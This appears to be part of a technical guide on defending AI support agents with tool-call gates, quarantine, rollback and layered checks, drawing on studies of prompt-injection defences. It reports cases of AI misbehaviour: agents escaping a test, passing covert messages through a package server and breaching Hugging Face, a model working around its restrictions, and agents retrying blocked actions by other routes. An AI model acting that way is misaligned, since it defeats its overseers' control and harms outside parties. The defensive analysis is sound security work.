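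| Repaired call | "45 euros can still be refunded on this order." | The repair may not be what the customer wanted |
| Silent alert | "This tool is unavailable", with a full alert to the staff | An honest agent can't learn from its mistake |

When an agent makes an ordinary mistake, it is usually best to refuse the call with a reason and a hint. LeanGuard's agents recovered somewhat more often with feedback, and MENTOR's suggestions appeared to account for much of its benefit. Auto mode returns the reason for each denial, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. Anthropic says that a wrongful denial then usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task.

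A gate that corrects a call works best when it proposes the correction to the agent instead of executing it. Suppose the agent requests a refund of 60 euros when only 45 remain refundable. If the gate paid 45 without informing the agent, the agent would tell the customer to expect 60. If the gate instead reports the 45-euro limit to the agent, the agent can explain the difference and submit a new call, which the gate checks as usual.

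A silent alert suits calls that no legitimate task needs, such as a call to the decoy tool `export_customer_table`. Staff receive the details, and the agent receives the message it would get if the tool were out of service. The gate should not report a false success, because the agent would act on it or pass it on to a customer.

Google's system normally returns the judge's reasons to the agent so it can explain the block to the user. The operator can replace them with a fixed message for each policy. If several policies block the same call, the system combines their messages and adds a general line for any policy without one. The combined message therefore reveals that more than one policy applied.

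A fixed denial message also avoids quoting the blocked call. Denial messages enter the model's context, so a quotation may repeat an attacker's instructions in text that appears to come from the gate.

### What a refusal gives away

A blocked call returns no protected data, but the refusal may still reveal information. *Causality Laundering* describes attacks in which an agent learns something from a denial and passes that information on through a later call that seems harmless. If a file request fails with "permission denied" instead of "not found", the error shows that the file exists. Several refusals together can show which records a company protects.

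For the support company, a message such as "refund denied because this account is under fraud investigation" would disclose the investigation to the agent, which could then mention it in its reply to the customer, even without an attacker. Ordinary taint tracking would not catch the reply, because it follows data that tools return, and the blocked tool returned nothing.

The number of possible messages limits how much the gate's verdicts can reveal. If the gate has *k* distinguishable responses, counting approval as one, then its verdicts on *n* calls reveal at most:

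*n* × log₂ *k* bits

If the gate answers each call with only yes or no, 20 calls can reveal at most 20 bits, enough for one yes-or-no fact about each of 20 people. If it has eight possible responses, the limit is 60 bits. Allowing fewer distinct responses or fewer calls reduces how much can leak.

*Causality Laundering* proposes a defence called the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which keeps a graph of the session's calls and the data they returned. When ARM denies a call, it adds the denial to the graph and links it to the next call. The model's reasoning is hidden, so ARM can't determine whether the denial influenced that call and treats the call as if it had been influenced. It then blocks any call that the graph connects to a denial through such a link.

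ARM blocked all three attacks in its evaluation, while a version without the graph blocked none. Each scenario was built so that one feature of the graph would decide the result, and only one scenario involved information from a denial. The test confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it can't measure how often ARM would interrupt legitimate work.

That could happen often. If the gate denies a refund and tells the agent to verify the customer first, the next call is `verify_customer`, which ARM would treat as suspicious. The published algorithm, applied literally, would then record a second denial, link that denial to the third call, and so on. An operator who wants agents to recover from mistakes could apply the link only to calls that send information outside. The support agent could then verify the customer after a denial, but a person would have to check its next email.

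A simpler approach is to write messages that reveal little. A hint can safely mention what the agent has left out, such as the verification step or an order number. If the reason for a refusal depends on confidential data, the gate should return the same message every time. A refund request for a stranger's order and one for an order that doesn't exist should both produce "This refund is not available." Staff can find the real reason in the log.

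### When refusals should end the run

Each further attempt at a forbidden call increases the chance that the judge will miss one. If the judge misses 5.7% of attempts, the rate Anthropic measured on synthetic examples of data theft, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 16% after 3 attempts and 69% after 20. Real verdicts on similar calls are not independent, so these figures probably overstate the risk, but an agent should not get unlimited attempts. The gate can also store each denial and apply it again if the agent repeats the same call, so that a judge whose verdicts vary can't approve it later.

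Auto mode stops the agent after 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user to step in. If no user is present, it ends the run. Anthropic measured a rate of 0.4% wrongful blocks per call, so three in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent. But an agent that is wrongly blocked often tries something similar. If each retry had a 50% chance of another wrongful block, about 10% of sessions with 100 calls would reach the limit through wrongful blocks alone. It is therefore better to hand the task to a person than to discard it.

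The support agent makes far fewer calls per session than a coding agent, so its limit on total denials can be much lower than 20. The company could hand a ticket to a person after three denials of any kind, counted across all sessions for that ticket so that a restart doesn't reset the total. A missing order number is usually an honest mistake and can count towards that limit. An attempt to email an outside address or call the decoy tool is more serious, and the company should restrict the session after the first one.

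## Quarantining a suspicious session

When the gate blocks the support agent's email to an outside address, the ticket's hidden text stays in the model's context and can influence its next reply. The agent may then try another address, request a refund, or save the instructions in a note that later sessions will read. Quarantine therefore restricts the whole session, because an attacker may have shaped anything the model now proposes.

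Much of the harm may still be preventable when an alert arrives. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *AIRLOCK*, measured this in groups of cooperating agents that had read faulty data. By the time of the alert, the agents had requested only one of the 76 harmful actions that a response could still have prevented. The other 75 would come from work that had not yet run, so cancelling pending calls would have prevented at most one of the 76.

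Ordinary mistakes persist in a similar way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty information from the agents' state. A language model labelled the runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

The word "quarantine" has another meaning in dual-model designs, where a "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and a separate model makes the tool calls. That separation is a permanent part of the design, whereas quarantining a session is a temporary response to an alert and applies to an agent that has tools.

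### Choosing how far to restrict the session

Some alerts are much stronger evidence than others, so the company can match the restriction to the trigger.

| Stage | What the support agent can still do | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| More approvals | Use all six tools, but a person approves every email and refund | The session opened a stranger's record |
| Read-only | Use `read_ticket` and `read_file` | The fake customer's details appeared in an email, or the agent called the decoy tool |
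| Frozen | Nothing | A second serious alert, or use of the session's credentials from elsewhere |

In the read-only stage, the agent can still draft a reply for a staff member to check, so an honest customer waits less. The company withdraws `search_customers` because every search would add private data to a context that an attacker may control. It also withdraws `verify_customer` because a successful verification unlocks refunds. Operators with other tools should also withdraw any that make web requests, even if those tools only read data.

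The gate can tighten these restrictions automatically, but only a person should loosen them. A misdirected agent may make twenty harmless calls before it returns to the attacker's instructions, so good behaviour during quarantine is weak evidence that the session is safe.

### Rings and a kill switch

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes open-source software with parts for this kind of graded restriction. The toolkit has four privilege rings for agents, numbered 0 to 3. The idea comes from computer processors, where the core of the operating system runs in ring 0 with full control and ordinary programs run in an outer ring with much less. The toolkit also gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000 and adjusts privileges as the agent's behaviour changes. If the company uses such a score, it should make sure a rising score can't end a quarantine.

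The toolkit can also limit how fast an agent acts. Microsoft's *Tutorial 14 — Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* describes how each ring has its own allowance of calls, which refills over time. A small allowance for suspicious sessions would give staff more time to respond before the harm grows.

A kill switch ends an agent immediately, which may leave a task half finished, such as a refund paid with no message to the customer. For tasks with several steps, the toolkit supports "sagas", a technique from database research in which a later action compensates for a completed step. Freezing a session is often better than killing it, because staff can still examine its state and resume it after a false alarm.

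Microsoft claims this toolkit is the first to address all ten risks on a list for AI agents by OWASP, a software security organization. The announcement mentions more than 9,500 software tests but does not report how often the rings or the kill switch contain a compromised agent. The design may also change, since Microsoft's specification for the rings, kill switch and quarantine, *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), was a draft in May 2026.

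The toolkit's policy engine keeps no state between calls, which makes it easy to run many copies. Another component therefore has to record which sessions are in quarantine and tell the engine with each call.

### Revoking credentials and blocking memory

Restricting a session at the gate doesn't disable credentials that work without the gate, so the company should revoke the session's credentials at the mail and payment services and cancel any unused approval tokens. This is much easier if each session has its own short-lived credentials, because revoking a mail password that every session shares stops the whole support desk.

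The company also has to replace any key that can create new credentials. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident, in which agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, gives an example from a separate test. Agents in that test found a signing key that earlier agents had left in openly readable storage and used it to create new administrator credentials, so revoking the old ones would not have stopped them.

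If the agent keeps notes from one session to the next, a note that contains the hidden instructions could compromise a later session whose own ticket is harmless. During quarantine, the gate should also block new notes and withhold any the session has saved since the agent read the suspicious ticket, which may have been long before the alert.

Zhan and colleagues found that stopping an agent's actions does not repair its memory. In one test, an assistant read a faulty device schedule before the alert, and the schedule entered the memory it used for later questions. Their system, Airlock, stopped every faulty lamp command after the alert. But the assistant answered none of its 45 questions correctly in any of the 55 runs with a late alert, whichever response to the alert the researchers used.

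### Stopping only the agents that used bad data

When several agents work together, freezing the one that caused the alert may be too late, because others may have already read its output. Airlock records which agents read which data. After an alert, it uses those records to find the agents and pending actions that depend on the faulty data.

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock in a building-automation system with three meeting rooms and a lobby. A planning agent read bookings from a calendar, and other agents set the lamps and posted announcements. An assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule, while a lobby agent followed a fixed timetable without using the calendar. The researchers corrupted a booking at the point where either the planner or one room's agent read it. They scored 161 runs across six model deployments, including some without a fault and some without containment.

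The model that read the corrupted booking accepted it in every run with a fault. Without containment, the agents carried out 135 wrong actions after the alert. They carried out none with either of Airlock's two responses:

- **Full quarantine** paused every agent that had used the bad data. When the fault began with the planner, this included the assistant, which left all 6 user questions unanswered.
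- **A selective cut** blocked only the lamp commands and announcements that the bad data could affect. The assistant answered 5 of its 6 questions correctly, and the remaining one concerned the corrupted room.

To find a selective cut, Airlock draws a graph of the paths from the bad data to actions that it must prevent. It can block parts of these paths with switches, such as one that pauses an agent or one that withdraws a single permission. Each switch *a* has a cost *c*(*a*), an estimate of the healthy work it would interrupt. Airlock then looks for the set of switches *C* that solves this problem:

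minimize Σ *c*(*a*) over all *a* in *C*, so that no path from the bad data to a protected action remains

It counts a switch only if the switch can take effect in time:

*t* + *β* + *L* < *d*

Here *t* is the current time, *L* is the expected delay before the switch takes effect, *β* is a planning margin of 50 milliseconds, and *d* is the earliest time the action could happen. With the default *L* of 400 milliseconds, Airlock would not rely on a switch to stop a lamp command due in 300 milliseconds. If time is short, it imposes a broader hold, waits for every machine to confirm it, and only then releases the healthy work.

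Another experiment compared Airlock with the controls in A2A, Google's software for connecting agents. Cancelling only the faulty agent prevented further harm in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented it in all 42 but preserved none of the work at risk. Both of Airlock's responses also prevented further harm in all 42 runs. Full quarantine preserved a median of 83% of the work, and the selective cut preserved 100%.

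These results assume a correct alert. In the main experiments, the researchers triggered the alerts themselves and told Airlock which data was faulty. They also excluded agents that actively try to evade Airlock. Airlock also needs up-to-date records. When 63 agents shared one coordinator, their records arrived up to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm.

The support company runs a separate session for each ticket, so it can fully quarantine one session while the others keep running. It would need tracing like Airlock's only if sessions shared data, such as notes about customers.

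### Preserving evidence and releasing the session

Before deleting or restarting a quarantined session, the company should save the session's context, its calls and their results, the gate's decisions and any emails still waiting. It should keep the copy in storage that no agent can read, because the copy may contain working credentials as well as the attacker's text. OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. The signing key that agents later found shows the risk of leaving such material within their reach.

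Someone who did not cause the alert should decide whether to release the session. For the support company, this rules out the agent and the customer whose ticket triggered the quarantine. As with approval requests, the reviewer should rely on the saved calls and the company's own records, not on the agent's explanation.

OpenAI uses a looser rule for an internal model that works unattended for long periods. A monitor examines the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user who started the session can then resume it if the alert was false. This may be reasonable when the model is under suspicion and the user is a trusted employee. At the support company, the same rule could let a thief resume their own session.

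If the alert was false, the reviewer can let the session continue. If the hidden text was real, the company should close the session and have a person answer the ticket, because a new session that read the ticket would encounter the same hidden text.

OpenAI's long-running model is also an example of release on a larger scale. The company paused all access after the model worked around its restrictions, then built new tests from those failures, trained the model further and added the monitor. Before restoring limited access, it replayed a small set of earlier incidents with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It did not publish the number of incidents or the share caught.

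### Holding back effects until the task is finished

Quarantine can't recall an email that the agent sent before the alert. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by treating a whole task as one transaction, whose changes take effect only after a final check.

1. While the agent works, Cordon applies file changes to a separate copy and puts outgoing actions in a queue called the outbox.
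2. It records which earlier results each change and action depends on.
3. At the end, it checks the complete task against the company's policy, the agent's permissions and the user's request.
4. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the outgoing actions. Otherwise it discards both.

With this arrangement, the support agent's refund and email would wait until the agent had finished the ticket. If the gate then found the fake customer's details in the email, it could cancel both the email and the refund. Kairos also holds outside changes until its monitor releases them.

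Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, in all of which an ordinary agent caused a harmful effect. Versions of existing defences stopped 14 of the harmful effects in time, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around risks that Cordon checks for, so this result is better evidence that the mechanism works than that it would catch unfamiliar attacks. The workflows' average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every risky transaction.

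Cordon covers only the operations that pass through it, and it can't reverse an outside effect after releasing it. If an email has already gone out, the company can only limit the damage, for example by warning the affected customers. Cordon records each release for this purpose. After a crash, it resends an action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### What a rollback can repeat

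Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that an operator can restore. Restoring one from before the agent read the malicious ticket would remove the hidden text from its context. It would not reverse the emails and refunds that followed, and the restored agent might repeat them.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) examined 12 checkpoint systems and found that some restore the conversation and the pending steps but not the files or running programs. Restoring a checkpoint in LangGraph reruns the steps after it, including their tool calls. When Zhan and colleagues used LangGraph's rollback to recover from faults, it repeated 25 actions on outside devices.

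In *ACRFence* (2026), the agent repeated a completed action in all 10 trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the 10 trials without one. A payment service often can't recognize such a repeat. Ordinary software retries a payment with the same reference number, so the service can reject the duplicate. But a language model writes the request again, as Wang and colleagues point out, and may write it differently.

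Suppose the support agent refunds 40 euros on a 100-euro order, and staff then restore a checkpoint from before the refund. A second refund of 40 euros would still be less than the 60 euros that remain refundable. The company's limit of one refund per order would block it only if the gate keeps its refund count outside the checkpoint.

A rollback can also restore a permission the agent has already used. *ACRFence* describes an employee who gets a manager's approval for one deletion, lets the agent carry it out, and then restores the agent to the moment after the approval. If the rollback also reverts the record of used approvals, the agent can use the same approval to delete something else. *Agent libOS* (2026) guards against this when it starts a copy of an agent from a checkpoint. It discards the model's pending actions, checks the saved permissions against the current ones, and removes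 any that are revoked, expired or limited to a fixed number of uses.

Even a safe rollback may not fix the cause of a failure. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the error was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### False alarms and alarms that outsiders provoke

Quarantining an honest session delays a customer, and many alerts will be false when attacks are rare. The company can limit the disruption by starting with reversible steps. Airlock distinguishes between a hold on a task or message, which it can lift, and the revocation of a credential, which it can't undo. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its long-session monitor cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt harmless work less often.

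An outsider may also trigger quarantine on purpose to disrupt the service. The damage depends mainly on how much one alert can stop. Freezing only the suspicious ticket's session delays only the sender's own request, but if the alert also revokes a shared password or stops every agent, one ticket can close the support desk. Automatic quarantine should therefore be limited to the session and its own credentials, leaving a person to decide whether to stop everything. It should not lock the customer's account, because someone else may have sent the ticket in that customer's name.

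The gate should restrict a session when the agent calls a decoy tool, but not when text in the session mentions the tool, because anyone can type its name into a ticket.

Someone could still send many suspicious tickets to keep the reviewers busy. At ten minutes each, 200 quarantined sessions would take more than 33 hours to review. The company can group alerts by sender and similar text, then limit new tickets from the accounts responsible. It should not switch off the trigger, since a real attack may be among the false alarms.

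### How slow detection delayed containment at OpenAI

Airlock confirmed containment within a fraction of a second of most alerts. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, people took far longer to recognize what was happening. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills and used Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages, to exchange messages and reach the internet.

| Date | What happened | OpenAI's response |
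|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory | Took the server offline, revoked credentials and saved its storage |
| 7 July | The tests resumed | – |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and set up a new message board | – |
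| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Began an investigation |
| 20 July | Staff linked the agents to the attack | Stopped the test, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts |

OpenAI began containment about a day after the alert on 19 July, but the attack had started eight days before that alert and was already over. Hugging Face had ended the attack itself two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Faster shutdown tools at OpenAI would have made little difference unless it had also recognized the problem earlier.

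The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack. Staff traced it to the test and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but they let the test continue. The response on 5 July was stronger, but it dealt with the server and its credentials rather than the agents' behaviour. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Some of the agents had trained while the first board existed, and after the tests resumed they found a new way to exchange messages.

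OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It is also working on a system that ends a test when nobody responds to an alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this claim after studying the incident.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The account of the decision on 27 June and of the containment after 19 July therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

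## Combining the layers

The support company's gate now has rules on single calls, canaries, order rules, taint rules and three stages of quarantine. For each call, it has to combine their results into one verdict and record the information later checks will use.

### The decision procedure

```
decide(call, session):
    checks  = [ fixed_rules(call, session.stage),
                canary_match(call),
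                order_rules(call, session.history),
                taint_rules(call, session.marks) ]
    verdict = strictest(checks)              # allow < ask < deny

    if verdict != deny and needs_judge(call):
        verdict = strictest([verdict, judge(call, session)])
    if verdict == ask:
        verdict = person(call)               # no answer in time: deny

    session.record(call, verdict, checks)    # counts, alerts, stage
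    if verdict == deny:
        return denial_message(call)

    result = run(call)
    session.update(result)                   # marks, completed steps
    return result
```

The gate applies the strictest verdict from any layer, so one denial blocks a call even if every other layer approves it. A check that fails with an error counts as a denial. If the model requests several calls at once, the gate handles them one at a time, because each decision may change the state that the next one depends on.

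The four checks at the top are fast, and the gate runs all of them even if one has already denied the call. Suppose the agent tries to email the fake customer's details to an outside address. The rule on recipients would block the email, but only the canary match shows that the agent was copying records, which triggers quarantine.

The judge model comes later because it is slow and costs money. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks an agent's privileges first, so that its judge never examines a call that the privilege check has rejected. This order also gives an attacker's text fewer chances to mislead the judge, because fixed rules settle some calls before they reach it. A person comes last because people take longest and pay less attention as the number of prompts grows. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues,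 2026) proposes a similar sequence that starts with identity, rate limits and tool permissions and ends by updating the session's records. The proposal comes from NeuralTrust, a security company, and includes no measurements.

### What the checks share

Most of the checks depend on something an earlier call left behind.

| Record | When the gate changes it | Which check uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Verified customers | `verify_customer` reports success | Order rule on refunds |
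| Customers whose records the session has read | `search_customers` returns a record | Taint rule on emails |
| Refunds per order and per customer | The gate allows a refund | Limits on number and total |
| Denials and alerts | The gate denies a call or finds a canary | Limit on denials, choice of quarantine stage |
| Quarantine stage | An alert raises it; a person lowers it | Fixed rules |

The gate counts a refund before the payment runs, so it must remove it from the count if the payment service reports a failure. Marks for data the agent has read must be in place before the model receives the result, or the gate could allow the next call based on an outdated record.

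### Tightening after violations

SafeHarness, a system built by Lin and colleagues, assigns each tool to one of five risk tiers: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. At the start of a session, it issues a token for each permitted tool. Each token expires after 10 minutes or 50 uses. SafeHarness blocks any call that lacks a valid token or exceeds the highest tier currently allowed.

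SafeHarness then uses fixed rules to give each remaining call a risk score from 0 to 1. It approves calls that score below 0.3, blocks those that score 0.7 or more, and sends the rest to a judge model. If the judge's verdict is uncertain, SafeHarness uses a further prompt to assess whether the call probably came from the user's wishes or from an injection. A separate filter removes suspicious instructions from text before the agent reads it.

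SafeHarness becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, in two ways:

- It tracks the share of the last 20 actions that involved a violation. Above 30%, every call goes to the judge, even one with a low risk score.
- Each time the judge finds a call unsafe, SafeHarness withdraws the highest remaining tier, starting with destructive tools and then network tools. If the judge concludes that an injection caused the call, SafeHarness also restores an earlier checkpoint.

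SafeHarness restores one tier after five safe actions in a row. An agent reduced to read-only tools could therefore regain all its tools by making 20 harmless calls, which the support company's quarantine would not allow.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on 200 tasks with simulated tools, once without an attack and once with each of five kinds of attack. The table gives results for a single agent that ran DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning.

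| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attacked tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 45.6% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 38.7% | 55.7% |
| Pattern matching and a judge model | 44.8% | 49.5% |
| SafeHarness | 26.4% | 67.5% |

Across all six combinations of agent design and reasoning mode, SafeHarness lowered the attack success rate by 16 to 25 percentage points, but 20% to 38% of attacks still succeeded.

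These rates are a weaker measure of the effect of injections than they appear to be. The undefended agent in the table behaved unsafely in 47.7% of the tasks where it gave a meaningful response without any attack, compared with 44.6% when instructions were hidden in tool output. Most tasks in the full benchmark are requests that an agent should refuse, so much of what counts as a successful attack is the agent complying with a bad request.

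Results from an attack that combined several methods give some support for letting layers influence one another. Without a defence, the combined attack succeeded 53.5% of the time, and planting false conversation history alone succeeded 55.5% of the time. With SafeHarness, these rates fell to 22.5% and 36.0%. The more obvious parts of the combined attack may have made SafeHarness stricter about the rest. Lin and colleagues credit the feedback between layers, but they did not run SafeHarness without that feedback or with any layer removed. The agent in the table took at most five steps per task, so the experiment could hardly test token expiry or the return of withdrawn tiers.

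### Costlier review only where needed

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a gate for coding agents that install "skills", packages of instructions and scripts from outside developers. It works in stages.

1. Before the agent first uses a skill, ClawSentry reviews the whole package with fixed rules and, if they don't settle the matter, a language model that can only read the files.
2. For each call, fixed rules decide the clear cases and compute a risk score.
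3. If the case is unclear, a language model reviews the call once.
4. If it is still unclear, another model investigates by reading files and the session's history. It can't write files, run commands or use the network.

The risk score *S* combines six ratings:

*B* = 0.40 × max(*D*₁, *D*₂, *D*₃) + 0.25 × *D*₄ + 0.15 × *D*₅

*S* = *B* × (1 + 0.70 × *D*₆ / 3)

*D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ measure the danger of the tool, its target and the command. *D*₄ measures recent risk in the session, *D*₅ measures how untrusted the agent is, and *D*₆ measures signs of injection. The formula takes the maximum of the first three ratings because they often describe the same danger, and adding them would count it several times. For example, if that maximum is 2 and *D*₄, *D*₅ and *D*₆ are 0, the score is 0.8, which ClawSentry classifies as medium risk. If *D*₆ is 3 instead, the same call scores 1.36, which is high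 risk. The score mainly determines how closely ClawSentry examines a call, and a fixed rule can block the call whatever its score.

In 300 test runs, the agents produced 8,310 events for ClawSentry to check. The single model review examined 1,036 of them and the investigating model 114, so there were 13.8% as many model reviews as events. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much time or money this saved.

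ClawSentry also records each denied action by its effect and target, such as deleting a particular password file, so it can recognize when the agent tries to get the same effect with another command or tool. It handles clear repeats without a model and sends uncertain ones to the investigating model.

On a benchmark of malicious skills, published attack success rates for five coding agents ranged from 33.5% to 49.7% without protection and from 9.1% to 15.0% with ClawSentry. The researchers then removed one component at a time from ClawSentry and tested each version on the same 60 cases, excluding runs that failed for technical reasons.

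| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full ClawSentry | 7 of 55 (13%) | 25% |
| Without package review | 14 of 59 (24%) | 31% |
| Without the record of denied effects | 11 of 57 (19%) | 30% |

Removing either component appears to make attacks easier, but with so few cases either difference could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two components contribute independently. Testing that would also require a version with both removed, because removing them one at a time doesn't show how far they overlap. If two layers block exactly the same attacks, removing just one changes nothing, so both look useless even though the gate needs one of them.

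Another experiment supports enforcing a verdict instead of passing it to the agent as advice. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time when ClawSentry blocked suspicious packages from running, compared with 24.6% when it let them run with a warning in their documentation.

On 58 ordinary tasks with harmless skills, the agents completed 98.7% with ClawSentry and all of them without it. The gate reduced task completion more when a skill was malicious, because the useful part of the task and the attack arrived in the same package. In a sample of 60 such cases, the agent completed 19 tasks without ClawSentry and 15 with it. None of the attacks in these experiments targeted ClawSentry's rules, so an attacker who had studied those rules might do better.

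### One blocking trigger is enough

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested attacks on OpenClaw, an agent with access to a person's email, chats, files and command line. They ran the agent on a real virtual machine with live test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet that held a small balance. They built a defence that combines a text filter with a tool-call gate, and both use only fixed rules.

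Each rule in the gate can return allow, review or block, and the gate applies the strictest result. One rule checks the type of tool, another the estimated cost of the call, and others the paths, addresses and commands in its arguments. The gate treats some combinations more strictly than their individual parts. For example, it blocks a network command that also contains disguised text. Operators can add their own rules, but these can't override a block from the built-in ones.

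Two of the rules depend on earlier calls. If the session has accessed sensitive data, any tool that could move data elsewhere needs a person's approval. If the gate has blocked too many calls in a session, it blocks all further ones. After each call, the gate inspects samples from the beginning, middle and end of a long output, hides passwords and keys it recognizes, and updates the session's record.

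With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, the defence cut the success rate of the 169 attacks from 27.2% to zero. Zhao and colleagues say they tailored the defence to the attacks in their benchmark. Seven of its rules cover targets of those attacks, such as wallets, firewall settings and email. An attack also counted as stopped if the gate sent the call to a person for review. This assumes that the person would reject the call, which Anthropic's paid testers seldom did.

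In 123 ordinary tasks, the gate sent 8 of 899 calls to a person and blocked one. These nine interruptions affected at most nine tasks, or about 7%. Many of the tools in these tasks fell outside the seven added rules, so an agent that works with more sensitive data would probably be interrupted more often. The filter and the gate were not tested separately.

### Choices left to the builder

The three systems differ in ways that the pseudocode leaves open.

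| Choice | SafeHarness | ClawSentry | LivePI's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which calls a model reviews | Those with a middling risk score, or all calls after many violations | Those that fixed rules leave unclear | None |
| Whether a model can relax a fixed rule | It can approve a middling score but not a call above the permitted tier | It can lower a risk rating for one specific action but can't remove a firm finding | No model takes part |
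| What happens to uncertain calls | Further questions to the judge | A person decides, or the gate blocks the call if nobody is present | A person decides |
| How past behaviour affects later calls | Withdraws tools, then restores them after safe actions | Raises the risk score for a limited time and remembers denied effects | Requires approval after access to sensitive data; blocks everything after too many denials |

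The support company would not let a judge approve anything a fixed rule has denied, since its fixed rules depend on definite facts such as the customer's address. It would use the judge only for outgoing emails, because fixed rules can check the other tools' arguments. It also has to decide what happens if the judge is unavailable. It could fail closed by holding emails until the judge recovers, while refunds continue.

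### When layers miss the same attacks

Suppose one layer misses 20% of attacks, another 30% and another 40%. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that get past all three is:

0.20 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.024, or 2.4%

But if every attack that defeats the best layer also defeats the other two, 20% get through, more than eight times as many. The other two layers then add no protection, although they still block some legitimate calls. The general formula is:

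P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses | A missed) × P(C misses | A and B missed)

Testing each layer separately gives only the first factor, the share of attacks that layer A misses. To estimate the others, a builder has to run layer B on the attacks that A missed, and layer C on those that both missed. If A misses 20% of attacks, B misses 60% of those, and C misses 80% of the rest, 9.6% of all attacks get through.

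Anthropic's published measurements for Claude Code show that different layers can miss many of the same attacks. Its improved judge was far more likely to miss an attack if the original judge had missed it. Some overlap is expected between two versions of one judge, but paid human testers also tended to miss the same commands as the judge. They rejected about 15% of the dangerous commands that the judge blocked and only 5% of those it allowed.

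Several things can cause layers to fail together.

Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both stages of SafeHarness's judge and to score the results. Text that causes the model to err at one stage may do the same at the other, and the scoring may then fail to detect the error.

Layers can fail together if they rely on the same wrong information. OpenClaw passed messages from strangers in a group chat to the model as if they came from its owner. When Zhao and colleagues tested five models without their defence, all 15 group-chat attacks succeeded against every model. A judge that compared each call with the user's request would have the same problem, because it would treat the stranger's message as the user's.

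Many of the company's checks share the assumption that an attack will look unusual. The thief who uses a ticket to obtain another customer's order details gets past all of them except the taint rule, which holds the emailed reply for a person to review. The judge might notice an unfamiliar name in the reply, but a customer could have an innocent reason to ask about someone else's order, such as a gift. Protection against this theft therefore depends almost entirely on the taint rule and the reviewer.

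A new layer is most useful when it relies on evidence the existing layers don't use. For example, checking before each search that the order belongs to the customer who opened the ticket would help more than adding another judge to read the thief's email. The check would stop the theft one call earlier, and it would work even if the taint rule failed.

### What extra layers cost

Because the strictest verdict wins, each layer can add wrongful blocks of its own. If the whole gate wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless calls and the errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a 40-call session is:

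1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

If four layers each had that error rate and never made the same mistake, the gate would block 2% of harmless calls and interrupt about 55% of such sessions. When layers share errors, the gate interrupts fewer sessions but also provides weaker protection.

The share of sessions a gate interrupts depends as much on session length as on the error rate per call. LivePI's gate interrupted 1% of calls in test tasks that averaged only about seven calls. At that rate, it would interrupt a third of 40-call sessions. The support agent makes about six calls per ticket, so a 0.5% error rate would interrupt 3% of its sessions, or 30 a day.

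These figures count interruptions, not failed tasks. A wrongful block may delay the agent by a few seconds if the error message includes an instruction to search by order number, while a wrongful quarantine can delay the customer until somebody reviews the session. The company should therefore tolerate fewer errors from checks that trigger quarantine than from checks that only deny a call.

Whether another layer is worth adding depends on what the existing layers miss. In the example with independent misses, the layers with miss rates of 20% and 30% together let 6% of attacks through. Adding the layer with a 40% miss rate lowers this to 2.4%, so it stops 36 more attacks in every 1,000. If it misses every attack that the best layer misses, it stops no additional attacks but still wrongly blocks some legitimate calls.

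### The malicious ticket, call by call

Suppose the model follows the hidden text in the malicious ticket and keeps trying to email customer records after each denial.

| Proposed call | What the checks find | Verdict | Change to the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | The ticket belongs to this session | Allow | Marked as having read untrusted text |
| `search_customers`, for all customers | No complete email address or order number | Deny | One denial |
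| `search_customers`, for a guessed order number | One complete order number | Allow | A stranger's record is in the context; emails and refunds now need approval |
| `send_email`, to the outside address | Wrong recipient; the session has read a stranger's record | Deny | Serious alert; only `read_ticket` and `read_file` remain |
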